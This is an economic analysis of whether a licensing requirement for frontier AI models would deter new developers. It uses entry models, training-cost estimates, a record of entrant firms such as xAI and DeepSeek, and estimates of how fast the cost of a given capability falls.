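In 1956 the economist Joe Bain defined a barrier to entry as an advantage that lets established sellers persistently charge more than a competitive price without attracting new firms. He counted large capital requirements as a barrier because industries with them tended to have high profits. George Stigler argued in 1968 that a barrier must be a cost that entrants bear and existing firms do not. If OpenAI had to raise billions to reach the frontier, then a newcomer's need to do the same is not a barrier by Stigler's definition.

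American courts have used both definitions, as McAfee and Mialon (2004) explain in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*. In a 1984 case against AT&T, the court called large capital requirements an important barrier. Two years later, another court applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers to entry in insurance. *Entry Barriers and Contemporary Antitrust Litigation* (2006) argues that judges often mention entry barriers in passing to justify a result, with little analysis.

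A frontier license fits Stigler's definition of a barrier better than capital does. Today's incumbents built their first frontier models without a license, so an entrant would bear a cost on its first model that they never bore. After that, every company would need approval for each new model, and Stigler would not count a cost that falls on everyone equally. Bain would count both the license and the capital as barriers if they kept prices high.

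OECD's *Barriers to Entry* (2006) retells a hypothetical case from the economist Harold Demsetz that neither definition handles well. A city sells a limited number of taxi licenses at whatever price the market will bear. Old and new drivers pay the same, so there is no barrier by Stigler's definition. The license price absorbs any extra profit, so there is none by Bain's either. Yet the city has fewer taxis than it would without the rule. A frontier license need not limit the number of developers, but a regulator with the staff to review only three applications a year might limit it by accident.

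The OECD paper advises competition authorities to focus less on definitions and more on whether firms will enter, when, and on what scale. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, gives a mathematical reason for setting Stigler's comparison aside. In his model, the number of entrants depends only on what an entrant has to spend. The incumbent's past spending makes no difference because it can't be recovered. It may be fair that incumbents also had to pay for their chips, but that doesn't make it easier for the next firm to enter.

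### Costs that deter only in combination

*What is a barrier to entry?* (McAfee, Mialon and Williams, 2004) draws a more useful distinction between primary barriers, which are costs that hinder entry on their own, and ancillary barriers, which do so only by making other barriers more effective. Several ancillary barriers can also add up to a primary one. A license would be a primary barrier if the regulator often refused it, but at most an ancillary one if it cost little and was nearly always approved.

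Their *Technical Appendix to "What Is a Barrier to Entry?"* shows how this works with two obstacles: a fixed cost that every firm pays, and customers' loyalty to the incumbent, which forces an entrant to charge less. The most that any customer would pay is 1, and each unit costs *c* to make. If the entrant must charge λ less than the incumbent and pay a fixed cost *f*, its profit comes to

(1 − *c* − 2λ)² / 9 − *f*

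and it enters only if *c* is below 1 − 2λ − 3√*f*. Take λ = 0.1 and *f* = 0.01 as an example. With loyalty alone, the firm enters once its unit cost is below 0.8. With the fixed cost alone, it enters at about 0.7. With both, it has to wait until the unit cost falls below 0.5. At a unit cost of 0.6, the firm could overcome either obstacle but not the two together. And if better technology steadily lowers unit costs for the whole industry, entry still comes, but later.

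In AI, the cost of switching models works much like brand loyalty. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a company that builds its product on an incumbent's model. The company gets better at adapting that model the more it uses it, and in their main analysis none of this experience carries over to a rival's model. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) also describes customers locked in to the dominant model providers, and notes that compliance costs can reinforce concentration. A license could therefore combine with switching costs as well as with the capital barrier, because an entrant's future customers keep gaining experience with the incumbent's model while the entrant waits for approval.

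### A small model of entry

The main question needs only a simpler model. A firm enters if

*p* × *V* × *d* > *K* + *L*

Here *p* is the firm's chance of success and *V* is what a successful model would earn over its life if released at once, so the firm's expected prize is *pV*. *K* is the capital cost and *L* is the money cost of the license. The factor *d* is the share of the model's value left after any delay, so *d* = 1 if there is no delay.

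Suppose *K* is $500 million and *L* is $20 million. These figures, like the others in this model, are illustrative. The license costs 4% as much as the capital. Without a license requirement, a firm enters if its expected prize exceeds $500 million. If it must pay for a license but does not have to wait, the expected prize must exceed $520 million.

Now suppose that approval takes three months and that a model loses half its value every six months. After three months the model keeps 2^(−3/6) of its value, or about 71%, so the delay costs 29%. The firm now needs an expected prize of $520 million divided by 0.71, or about $735 million. For four firms with different prospects, the results are as follows:

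| Expected prize | No license | License, no delay | License and three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| $510 million | Enters | Stays out | Stays out |
| $700 million | Enters | Enters | Stays out |
| $1.5 billion | Enters | Enters | Enters |

The license is redundant for the first firm because the capital cost alone keeps it out. The last firm can easily afford to wait. The license decides the outcome only for the two in the middle, whose expected prizes lie between $500 million and $735 million. For the firm with an expected prize of $700 million, the delay costs about $205 million, ten times as much as the license itself.

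This is why the ratio of *L* to *K* is a poor guide to the license's effect. If ten potential entrants all expect to earn about $300 million, the license excludes none of them. If six expect to earn between $600 million and $700 million, it excludes all six, even though it costs 4% of the capital in both cases. The effect depends on the delay and on how many firms can only just justify a $500 million training bill, and the ratio leaves out both.

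By the same reasoning, an extra cost need not exclude anyone. Potential frontier developers are few and differ greatly in money and talent, so there may well be a year in which none of them is near the margin. The margin is also imprecise in practice, because founders and investors have to guess *p* and *V*, and some will go ahead on a guess that is much too high.

The six-month half-life is also a guess, though a reasonable one. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) report in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model for only four months, from August to December 2025, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. But GPT-5 still had some value after December, and they think later models may stay relevant for longer. With a half-life of a year, a three-month delay would reduce a model's value by 16%.

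The 29% figure also depends on competitors continuing to improve while the firm waits. If every frontier developer had to wait the same three months, an entrant would lose less ground to them. The approval process might also overlap with work the firm had to do anyway, which would make the effective delay shorter than the official one.

### When training gets cheaper

If *K* falls to $10 million and *L* stays at $20 million, the license makes up two thirds of the cost of entry. It raises the expected prize a firm needs from $10 million to $30 million with no delay, and to about $42 million with the same three-month wait.

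These figures assume that the cheaper model still needs a license and that the license does not get cheaper along with the training.

Suppose both assumptions hold and the capital cost of a capability starts at $500 million and halves every year. A firm with an expected prize of $250 million could enter after one year if it needed no license. A $20 million license would delay its entry by about six weeks, and the three-month approval would bring the total delay to about eight months. The delay is longer than the approval because the firm must wait for training costs to fall enough to offset the value it will lose.

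If no license were required, a smaller firm with an expected prize of $25 million could enter after a little over four years. With the license cost alone, it has to wait another 2.3 years, until training costs only $5 million. With the three-month delay as well, it never enters, because its prize is worth less than $18 million and it would lose money on the license even if training were free.

According to the OECD paper, many competition authorities treat two years as the longest acceptable delay when they judge whether new firms will arrive in time to restore competition. Only the larger firm's delay falls within that limit. But two years is far too long for a product that loses half its value every six months, because only 6% of the original value would be left.

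The example also overstates what both firms would earn, because it keeps their prizes constant even as better models go on sale. A fixed license cost matters even more when the prize shrinks. If the prize shrinks as fast as the training cost, a firm that once expected $700 million from a $500 million investment now expects $14 million from a $10 million one. Its percentage return would be the same if no license were required, but a $20 million license would cost more than the entire prize, so the firm would not enter.

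Costs could fall at the frontier itself, too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what would happen if developers stopped scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The cost of reaching the frontier might then drop quickly, and a concentrated industry could open up to new companies. Many firms would approach the margin at about the same time, and a license that had made no difference for years could exclude several of them, even if it was tied to the frontier.

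### How incumbents can gain from a cost they share

Incumbents may want a frontier license for protection even though it costs them money too. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain that a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises everyone's costs if the rule lets it raise its price by more than its own average cost goes up. The firm doesn't have to drive its rivals out of business, because rivals with higher costs sell less and charge more. It also doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

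Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products during GPT-5's four months as its flagship. A license cost of $20 million would have been a third of one percent of that. If having fewer competitors let a company of that size raise its prices by half a percent without losing customers, the added revenue would exceed the cost of the license. A three-month delay could hurt it more, because it could use up most of a model's time as the flagship. An incumbent that wanted a license to hamper its rivals should therefore prefer one that requires expensive paperwork to one that imposes a long wait.

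Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that economists developed this theory mostly for costs that grow with each unit sold. A license is closer to a fixed cost. It barely affects the price of each chatbot answer, so it would help incumbents mainly by keeping some firms from entering the market.

Something like this seems to have happened in the American cement industry, where plants are very expensive and a 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act added a permit. Ryan (2005), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, reports that the industry put the cost of complying with the permits at roughly $5 million to $10 million. New plants also needed an additional environmental certification. Firms entered local markets less often after 1990, and Ryan estimates that the sunk cost of entry rose significantly, although the cost of making cement did not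 measurably change. Incumbents gained because they faced less competition. In the version published in 2012, Ryan estimates the total loss to buyers and producers at between $810 million and $3.2 billion, and warns that the usual method, adding up compliance costs, would have missed the harm to buyers and wrongly shown incumbents as losers.

Comparing *L* with *K* is a version of that usual method. The cement rule was harsher on entrants than a frontier license would have to be, because the extra certification applied only to new plants, while incumbent AI developers would need approval for their next models too. Cement is also expensive to transport, so one missing plant can matter a lot to nearby builders. Ryan compares the years before and after 1990, so some of the change may have had other causes.

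### License risk makes capital dearer

So far, *K* and *L* have been separate costs in the model, but a license can also raise the price of capital. Suppose investors put $500 million into a firm with a 50% chance of building a successful AI model. To break even on average, they need success to be worth $1 billion, or $2.00 for each dollar they invest. Now suppose the firm also needs a license that costs $20 million and carries a 10% chance of refusal after training, but causes no delay. The chance that the AI model works and reaches the market drops to 45%, so success has to be worth about $1.16 billion, or $2.22 for each dollar invested.

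If the regulator decides before training instead, a refused firm loses the $20 million but keeps the $500 million. Success then needs to be worth only about $1.04 billion. For the same license cost and chance of refusal, the required value rises by 4% if the regulator decides before training and 16% if it decides after. The difference would be smaller if the firm had to commit to buying chips before it could apply.

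Some economists, including Stigler, argue that well-functioning capital markets will finance any reasonable plan, however large, at a fair rate. Even if they are right, a fair rate has to cover the risk that the developer is refused a license. The OECD paper also reports the opposing view that wealthy, experienced companies can usually borrow more cheaply than unknown ones, even after adjusting for risk. An incumbent with several approved models would look less risky to a lender.

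A failed firm may be able to sell its chips or rent out its data center, but it can't recover the money it spent on compliance. If it could recover $300 million of its $500 million, it would have only $200 million at risk, and the $20 million license would be 10% of that. A firm that rents all its computing has no hardware to sell or rent out, so it couldn't reduce its losses this way.

Uncertainty can make a firm wait even when entry looks profitable on average. In another model from the technical appendix, McAfee and colleagues describe an entrant that does not know whether the incumbent will fight it. Put a regulator in the incumbent's place, with a probability α of being too strict to approve the firm. If the firm enters now and the regulator is strict, it loses its sunk cost σ. If the regulator is lenient, it earns a profit π in each of two periods. By waiting one period, it gives up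 the first profit but finds out which kind of regulator it faces. It therefore waits if

α × σ > (1 − α) × π

If the firm has $500 million at stake and could earn a profit of $200 million per period, it waits if it thinks the chance of a strict regulator is above 29%. The cutoff is the same for a cheaper model if profits shrink in proportion to costs. It would rise to 95% for a $10 million model that could still earn $200 million per period, but a model that cheap will rarely earn that much. The risk of refusal can therefore deter both expensive and cheap projects, whereas a fixed license cost matters mostly for cheap ones.

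A firm that waits learns something only if other firms apply in the meantime. The first few decisions under a new license would therefore have an outsized effect, since investors would use them to judge other firms' chances.

### One missing firm matters more when there are few

Schmalensee's model also shows how the loss of one entrant affects customers. An incumbent faces *N* entrants selling the same product, and each entrant must sink a fixed cost to enter. Production costs nothing. If demand is set so that nobody would pay more than 1, the price is 1/(*N* + 2), and *N* entrants can profitably enter only if the fixed cost is below 1/(*N* + 2)².

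The number of entrants therefore changes in steps. Two can enter if the fixed cost is below 0.0625. Both still enter if the cost rises by 4% from 0.0590 to 0.0614, but only one does if it rises by 4% from 0.0615 to 0.0640. The price then rises by a third, from 1/4 to 1/3. In a market with ten entrants, losing one would raise the price by only 9%.

Frontier AI has few firms, so it is closer to the first market than to the second. However, its products are not identical and customers can choose open-weight models, so one missing firm would probably affect prices by less than a third. Schmalensee also shows that extra entrants can be wasteful for society, because each one spends the fixed cost again to win business from the others. Customers still gain from lower prices, and competition policy in the United States is based mostly on their interests.

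### A license as a recommendation

A license could also help an entrant. Customers who cannot easily judge a product tend to buy from an established company, so a new firm has to offer discounts to offset the perceived risk. The OECD paper gives the example of software that keeps mainframe computers running. Customers for whom a failure of even a few hours would be catastrophic may refuse to try an unknown supplier at any price until several other customers have done so. Hospitals and banks might be just as wary of an unknown developer's AI model, and government approval could reassure them.

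In the entry model, this raises *p*. Suppose the firm with an expected prize of $700 million has a 35% chance of earning $2 billion. The license and the three-month delay would keep it out at those odds, but it would enter if approval improved its chances to 37%. It would need a 51% chance to be as well off as it would be without the license requirement, and few certificates are likely to be persuasive enough to raise its chances that much.

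How much a license would reassure customers depends on what the regulator tests. If the regulator tests only whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a bank still won't know whether the model makes mistakes with loan applications. Incumbents would hold the same license, so it would help an entrant catch up only if customers had trusted the entrant less to begin with. That is likely for an unknown firm, but much less likely for one with a famous founder and billions of dollars.

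A voluntary certificate could provide the same reassurance, and firms that didn't expect to gain from it could release their models without waiting. The benefit to unknown firms is therefore a good argument for government testing but a weak one for compulsory approval.

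## How high the capital barrier is and who has crossed it

The entry model above assumed a capital cost of $500 million, which is about the cost of training Grok 4, the model xAI released in July 2025. But that covers only one training run, and the leading developers now spend several times as much on computing every month. Whether startups are "already excluded" depends on how much of this spending they have to match.

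### The price of a final training run

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders have to estimate it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, an organization that tracks trends in AI, did this in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* for 45 models that were each among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. They estimated how many chips each run used and for how long, and assigned the run a share of the chips' cost based on how much of their useful life it used. They added 23% for the equipment that connects the chips, plus the cost of electricity. By this measure, the cost of a frontier run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1).

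They also calculated what the same runs would have cost on rented chips. The growth rate was similar, at 2.6, but the costs were about twice as high on average. Most frontier developers own their hardware or have special terms, so the lower figures fit them better. A new firm without a data center may have to pay closer to the higher figures.

A firm that buys its chips, by contrast, needs the whole purchase price at the start. Bruegel's *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024) reports that Meta was building a system with 350,000 H100 chips at around $30,000 each, or more than $10 billion in total. If such chips last four years, a three-month run on all of them uses up a sixteenth of their life. Epoch's method would therefore count about $650 million of the purchase price toward the cost of the run, even though Meta had to pay the full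 amount upfront.

Researchers are expensive too. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and found that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of it and computing for the rest.

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Costs have since grown a little more slowly than they expected. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, after inflation. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year, as the 2024 forecast assumed, it would have cost about eighteen times as much. The most expensive runs therefore still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, though the chart covers only models that Epoch has enough information to price.

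Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 H100s for almost 15 weeks. At a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $490 million. A second calculation, based on the price of the chips and electricity, gives the same figure. Both calculations use the same chip-hour estimate, which Epoch inferred from vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement doesn't confirm that estimate.

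### Most of the computing comes earlier

R&D compute also covers the experiments and artificial training data that come before the final run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before starting an expensive run. Grok 4 may be an example of a run that only partly succeeded. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some people suspect xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

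Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, measured how much of the computing comes before the final run. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that each company released, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

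| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

The companies spent four to ten times as much on all their R&D compute as on final runs. The last column covers several models for each company, so the final run for any single model cost less than the figure shown.

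The shares are rough estimates. Denain and Wu had to assume what the chips cost per hour and how efficiently each company used them. Z.ai's total includes only the computing it bought from others, and nearly half of MiniMax's final-run spending may have gone to a series of video models. Without those models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, although some of its R&D spending would also have to be removed from the total.

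A newcomer also doesn't need to repeat every experiment. It can read published research, study rivals' models or train on their answers, and so spend more of its money on final training runs. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai was also behind the frontier, and its share was close to OpenAI's. With data on only three companies, Denain and Wu could not tell how much a follower saves.

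The leading developers' compute budgets have grown rapidly since 2024. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Part of this money pays for running models for customers, and a firm that has yet to enter the market has few. But less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If at least half of the third-quarter bill went to R&D, Anthropic spent about as much on R&D in those three months as OpenAI did in all of 2024.

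Newcomers may also have to pay more for the same computing. About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute came from short-term deals. Anthropic said in its filing that this "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). To get the lower price, Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. They cover about two decades (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company with no revenue would struggle to make such long commitments unless a rich backer guaranteed the payments.

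### What DeepSeek's $6 million left out

The best-known evidence that the barrier is low is DeepSeek's report in December 2024 that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million. V3 was only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time, and many people concluded that almost anyone could now build a frontier model.

DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. It said in its paper that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. The total also left out salaries. The run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. Buying them at $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million, about ten times the reported figure.

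If DeepSeek's final runs took up between 10% and 23% of its R&D compute spending, as at the companies in the table, then the computing behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $60 million. This is only a guess, because DeepSeek has not published accounts as MiniMax and Z.ai have, but even $60 million would be very cheap by OpenAI's standards.

In September 2025, DeepSeek reported an even lower cost, $294,000, for training its reasoning model, R1. That covered only the extra training that turned V3's base model into R1.

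Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that the $6 million figure omits research, but they don't think the omission matters much. They point out that OpenAI's research costs would also have to be added to the $100 million or more it spent training GPT-4. They also argue that DeepSeek has already done the research, so anyone can now train a model as good as V3 for about $5 million.

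Their first reply is fair, because DeepSeek is still far cheaper when research costs are added to both sides. The second is true only of a firm that has the skill to follow DeepSeek's method and is satisfied with a model that was good in 2024. A firm that wants to compete with the models of late 2026 has to find out for itself what works today, because the leading developers no longer publish much of that. The $6 million figure understates the price of entry because it excludes this research, which is the larger expense.

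### The record of entrants

The table below lists six of the new firms that have crossed the capital barrier, with rounded sums. Which model counts as a firm's first competitive one is partly a matter of judgment.

| Firm | Founded | Raised before the model | First competitive model | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | About $12 billion | Grok 3, February 2025 | At or very near it |
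| DeepSeek | July 2023 | No outside money; a hedge fund paid | V3, December 2024 | Slightly behind |
| Mistral | April 2023 | About $500 million | Mistral Large, February 2024 | Behind GPT-4, then almost a year old |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Over $1 billion | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Some months behind |
| MiniMax | Late 2021 | About $1 billion | M2, October 2025 | Some months behind |
| Z.ai | June 2019 | About $1 billion | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | Some months behind |

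xAI's case is the most damaging to the claim that capital already keeps everyone out. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was the first model in its dataset trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If a law had required a license for runs of that size, the first applicant might well have been a company less than two years old, ahead of OpenAI and Google. By the end of 2025, xAI was probably fifth in the world in computing capacity among frontier labs. Few startups have a founder as rich as Musk, though, so the case shows that a new firm can cross the barrier with $12 billion and not that an ordinary one can.

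The other five needed far less, but none reached the frontier with the model in the table. Moonshot came close in July 2026 with Kimi K3, more than three years after its founding. MiniMax's R&D compute for a year cost about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. An American firm with the same money would have a harder time. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products in mainland China, so Chinese firms face less competition at home, and some have had government investors.

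A company can build a good model and still earn little from it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. An entrant can therefore pay for training and still have little effect on the leaders' business, although free open-weight models can push down prices even when their developers earn nothing from them.

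In the United States, investors have funded AI companies before there was a model to judge. Safe Superintelligence, founded in June 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, founded in February 2025 by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion within five months. Reflection AI, founded in 2024, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models. None of the three had released a frontier model by the end of 2025.

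Two billion dollars would pay for four training runs like Grok 4's. It would have covered less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. If one of these labs spent the full $2 billion on R&D compute and divided it in the proportions Denain and Wu found, about $190 million to $450 million would go to final training runs. That is enough for one serious attempt at the frontier, but probably not for a second if the first fails.

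A list of only the successful entrants makes entry look easier than it is. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, raised about $1.5 billion and announced a model in March 2024 that it described as close to GPT-4. Later that month, Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff. Although its model was good, Inflection had not found a business that could pay for training the next one.

Many entrants have also needed help from the companies they hoped to compete with. Bruegel's paper argues that training costs are the main barrier to entry and push startups into deals with large technology firms, which provide computing power and customers in return for access to the startups' models. OpenAI took money from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Goldstein and Salib reply that capital usually comes from earlier successful ventures, and that none of these investors owns or controls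 its startup outright. Still, a startup that depends on a rival's data centers can enter only if the rival finds the deal worthwhile. xAI and DeepSeek avoided this dependence by finding other backers.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

If the economics of AI favor one or two firms, new entrants will eventually fail with or without a license. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Railways are a standard example, because a second track between the same towns costs about as much as the first and may not increase the total number of passengers.

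Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. Training is expensive and each additional answer is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as a company serves more customers. One company can also develop several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can. Talent, data and chips are scarce, and the first firms to enter have an advantage. They conclude that governments should keep the market open to new firms and might have to regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities.

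Goldstein and Salib disagree, arguing that a fixed cost should be compared with the size of the market. Some people speculated that training GPT-5 cost $1 billion, but OpenAI was expected to take in more than $13 billion in 2025. Many industries with high fixed costs, such as airlines, have room for several firms.

Their comparison leaves out most R&D compute, as the DeepSeek figure does. Anthropic's accounts allow a comparison that includes it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute, more than half of it for R&D. R&D compute therefore took at least 27% of revenue, before staff costs. That is much more than one thirteenth, though a market this large could still support several firms.

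The market is also growing, and the number of firms it can support depends on whether revenue grows faster than R&D costs. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times what it was a year earlier, while its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. But from the second quarter to the third, revenue rose 47% and operating expenses rose about 65%. Those expenses included a $2 billion charge for charitable donations, and one quarter is too little to establish a trend.

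Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having many users gives a company a lasting advantage. Earlier writers thought that more users would provide more data, which would improve the model and attract still more users. But developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with answers that a computer can check. This requires good practice problems, which engineers can build without any customers.

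Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that the developer of a leading model has little time to charge high prices, because they expect close followers to catch up with cheaper models within months. A model's performance improves slowly as training compute increases, so a follower can use much less compute and lose only a little performance. Training costs also fall over time. They compare the leader to a railway whose competitors can lay the same track at a cost that halves every eight months.

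Prices seem to be under pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The lead has also changed several times, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all had some claim to the best model. If frontier AI were a natural monopoly, the market should look more settled by now, although railways also had many competitors before they consolidated.

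The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, and Goldstein and Salib accept that about four firms dominate the frontier. They disagree about how much power those few firms have when cheaper models follow so closely. If Goldstein and Salib are right that the followers keep prices down, a license would harm competition most if it covered followers as well as leaders. A license limited to the few most capable models would leave most of that competition unaffected.

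### Whom the barrier keeps out

A firm that can spend only a few million dollars a year on computing has little hope of training a competitive general-purpose model from scratch. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing in a year, excluding staff, and was still some months behind the frontier. Nearly all startups and university groups have far less to spend. They can adapt open-weight models, but for now the capital barrier keeps them from the frontier with or without a license requirement.

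The record suggests that firms that have raised around $1 billion can build a model some months behind the best, and perhaps catch up later with more money. The claim that startups are already excluded is true of these firms only in the sense that they can't lead, since they can still compete.

A new firm can attempt the frontier with several billion dollars. Staying there costs much more, but revenue from customers can cover part of that cost. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. On net, it had therefore used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, even though it had spent far more on computing. Its planned share sale would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

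Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's example that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. But an entrant has to raise its first few billion dollars on its founders' reputations, without revenue like Anthropic's, and only a few teams can do that. The capital barrier is weakest for large technology companies that are not yet at the frontier, such as Apple, because they can pay from their own profits.

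The firms for which a license could make a difference in 2026 are therefore few and rich. Only five labs led the world in computing capacity at the end of 2025, though one of them, xAI, had entered less than three years earlier. A company that wanted to repeat xAI's entry in 2027 would probably need much more than $12 billion, because the leaders' budgets keep growing. A company that only wanted to match Grok 3 would need far less than xAI did.

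## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

The compute a firm would need to match Grok 3 today depends on how quickly training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, matching Grok 3 in December 2026 takes about a seventh of what xAI used in early 2025. If it falls by a factor of six each year, matching Grok 3 takes less than a twenty-fifth. Researchers have published both rates, and others well outside that range.

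### How costs can rise and fall at once

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, the defense analyst Paul Scharre (2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs, which one side cites, was doubling about every ten months. He also estimated that the cost of training a model to any given level, which the other side cites, was falling by a factor of about 1,000 every five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

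Suppose the best model of Year 0 costs $100 million to train. Suppose also that the cost of the frontier grows 2.4-fold a year, as it did from 2016 to 2024, and that the cost of any fixed capability falls fourfold a year:

| Year | Cost of that year's best model | Cost of matching the Year 0 model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $240 million | $25 million |
| 2 | $580 million | $6.3 million |
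| 3 | $1.4 billion | $1.6 million |
| 4 | $3.3 billion | $390,000 |

Both columns follow from the same improvement. Each year, a dollar buys four times as much effective training as the year before, and the leaders spend 2.4 times as much, so their effective training budget grows 9.6-fold.

A firm with $10 million could match the Year 0 model after about 20 months, when the newest frontier model would cost about $430 million. If its budget stayed at $10 million, its models would keep improving but fall further behind, and after five years they would trail the frontier by almost three years. If its budget instead grew to stay at a tenth of the leaders', they would remain about one year behind.

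### How researchers estimate the rate

The usual historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They began with a known relationship between a model's size, its training data and its errors:

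*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the prediction error, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model, and the other letters are constants. To represent improving methods, the researchers let each parameter and each piece of text count for more every year. In the version that best predicted held-out results, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was about five to 14 months.

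This estimate covers only pretraining and leaves out the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason, which has produced much of the progress since 2023. The same analysis found that extra compute contributed more to progress than better methods did.

A newer estimate draws on a much wider range of abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They could compare models that had never taken the same test, because the method estimates how hard each benchmark is as well as how capable each model is. They then related capability to compute:

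*C* = *k* × log(*F*) + *b*

Capability can be written as *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute in FLOP, *k* measures how much a model gains from more compute, and *b* measures the quality of its methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models make it possible to separate *k* from *b*. The models within each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so any difference in capability should come from compute. They give an average *k* of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

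The weak point is *k*, which is based on four models in each generation. Llama 2 alone would give a fourfold fall per year, while Llama 3.1 would give a twentyfold fall. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no improvement) to 50. The central figure rises from six to nine if one follows the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. It tracks the least compute anyone had yet used to reach each level of capability, among models from 2023 to 2025. By this measure, which includes post-training, the requirement fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. Some of this drop probably reflects wasteful starting points. If the first model to reach a level used far more compute than it needed, as Grok 3 may have done, the next one looks like a huge advance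 in method even if it was only trained competently.

An entrant that avoids the first model's waste saves money whatever caused that waste. But it saves this money only once, so a forecast that assumes the same saving every year is too optimistic. For planning, an annual fall in cost of between threefold and ninefold seems the most defensible assumption, though there is a good chance that the true rate is higher or lower.

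### From $100 million to $1 million

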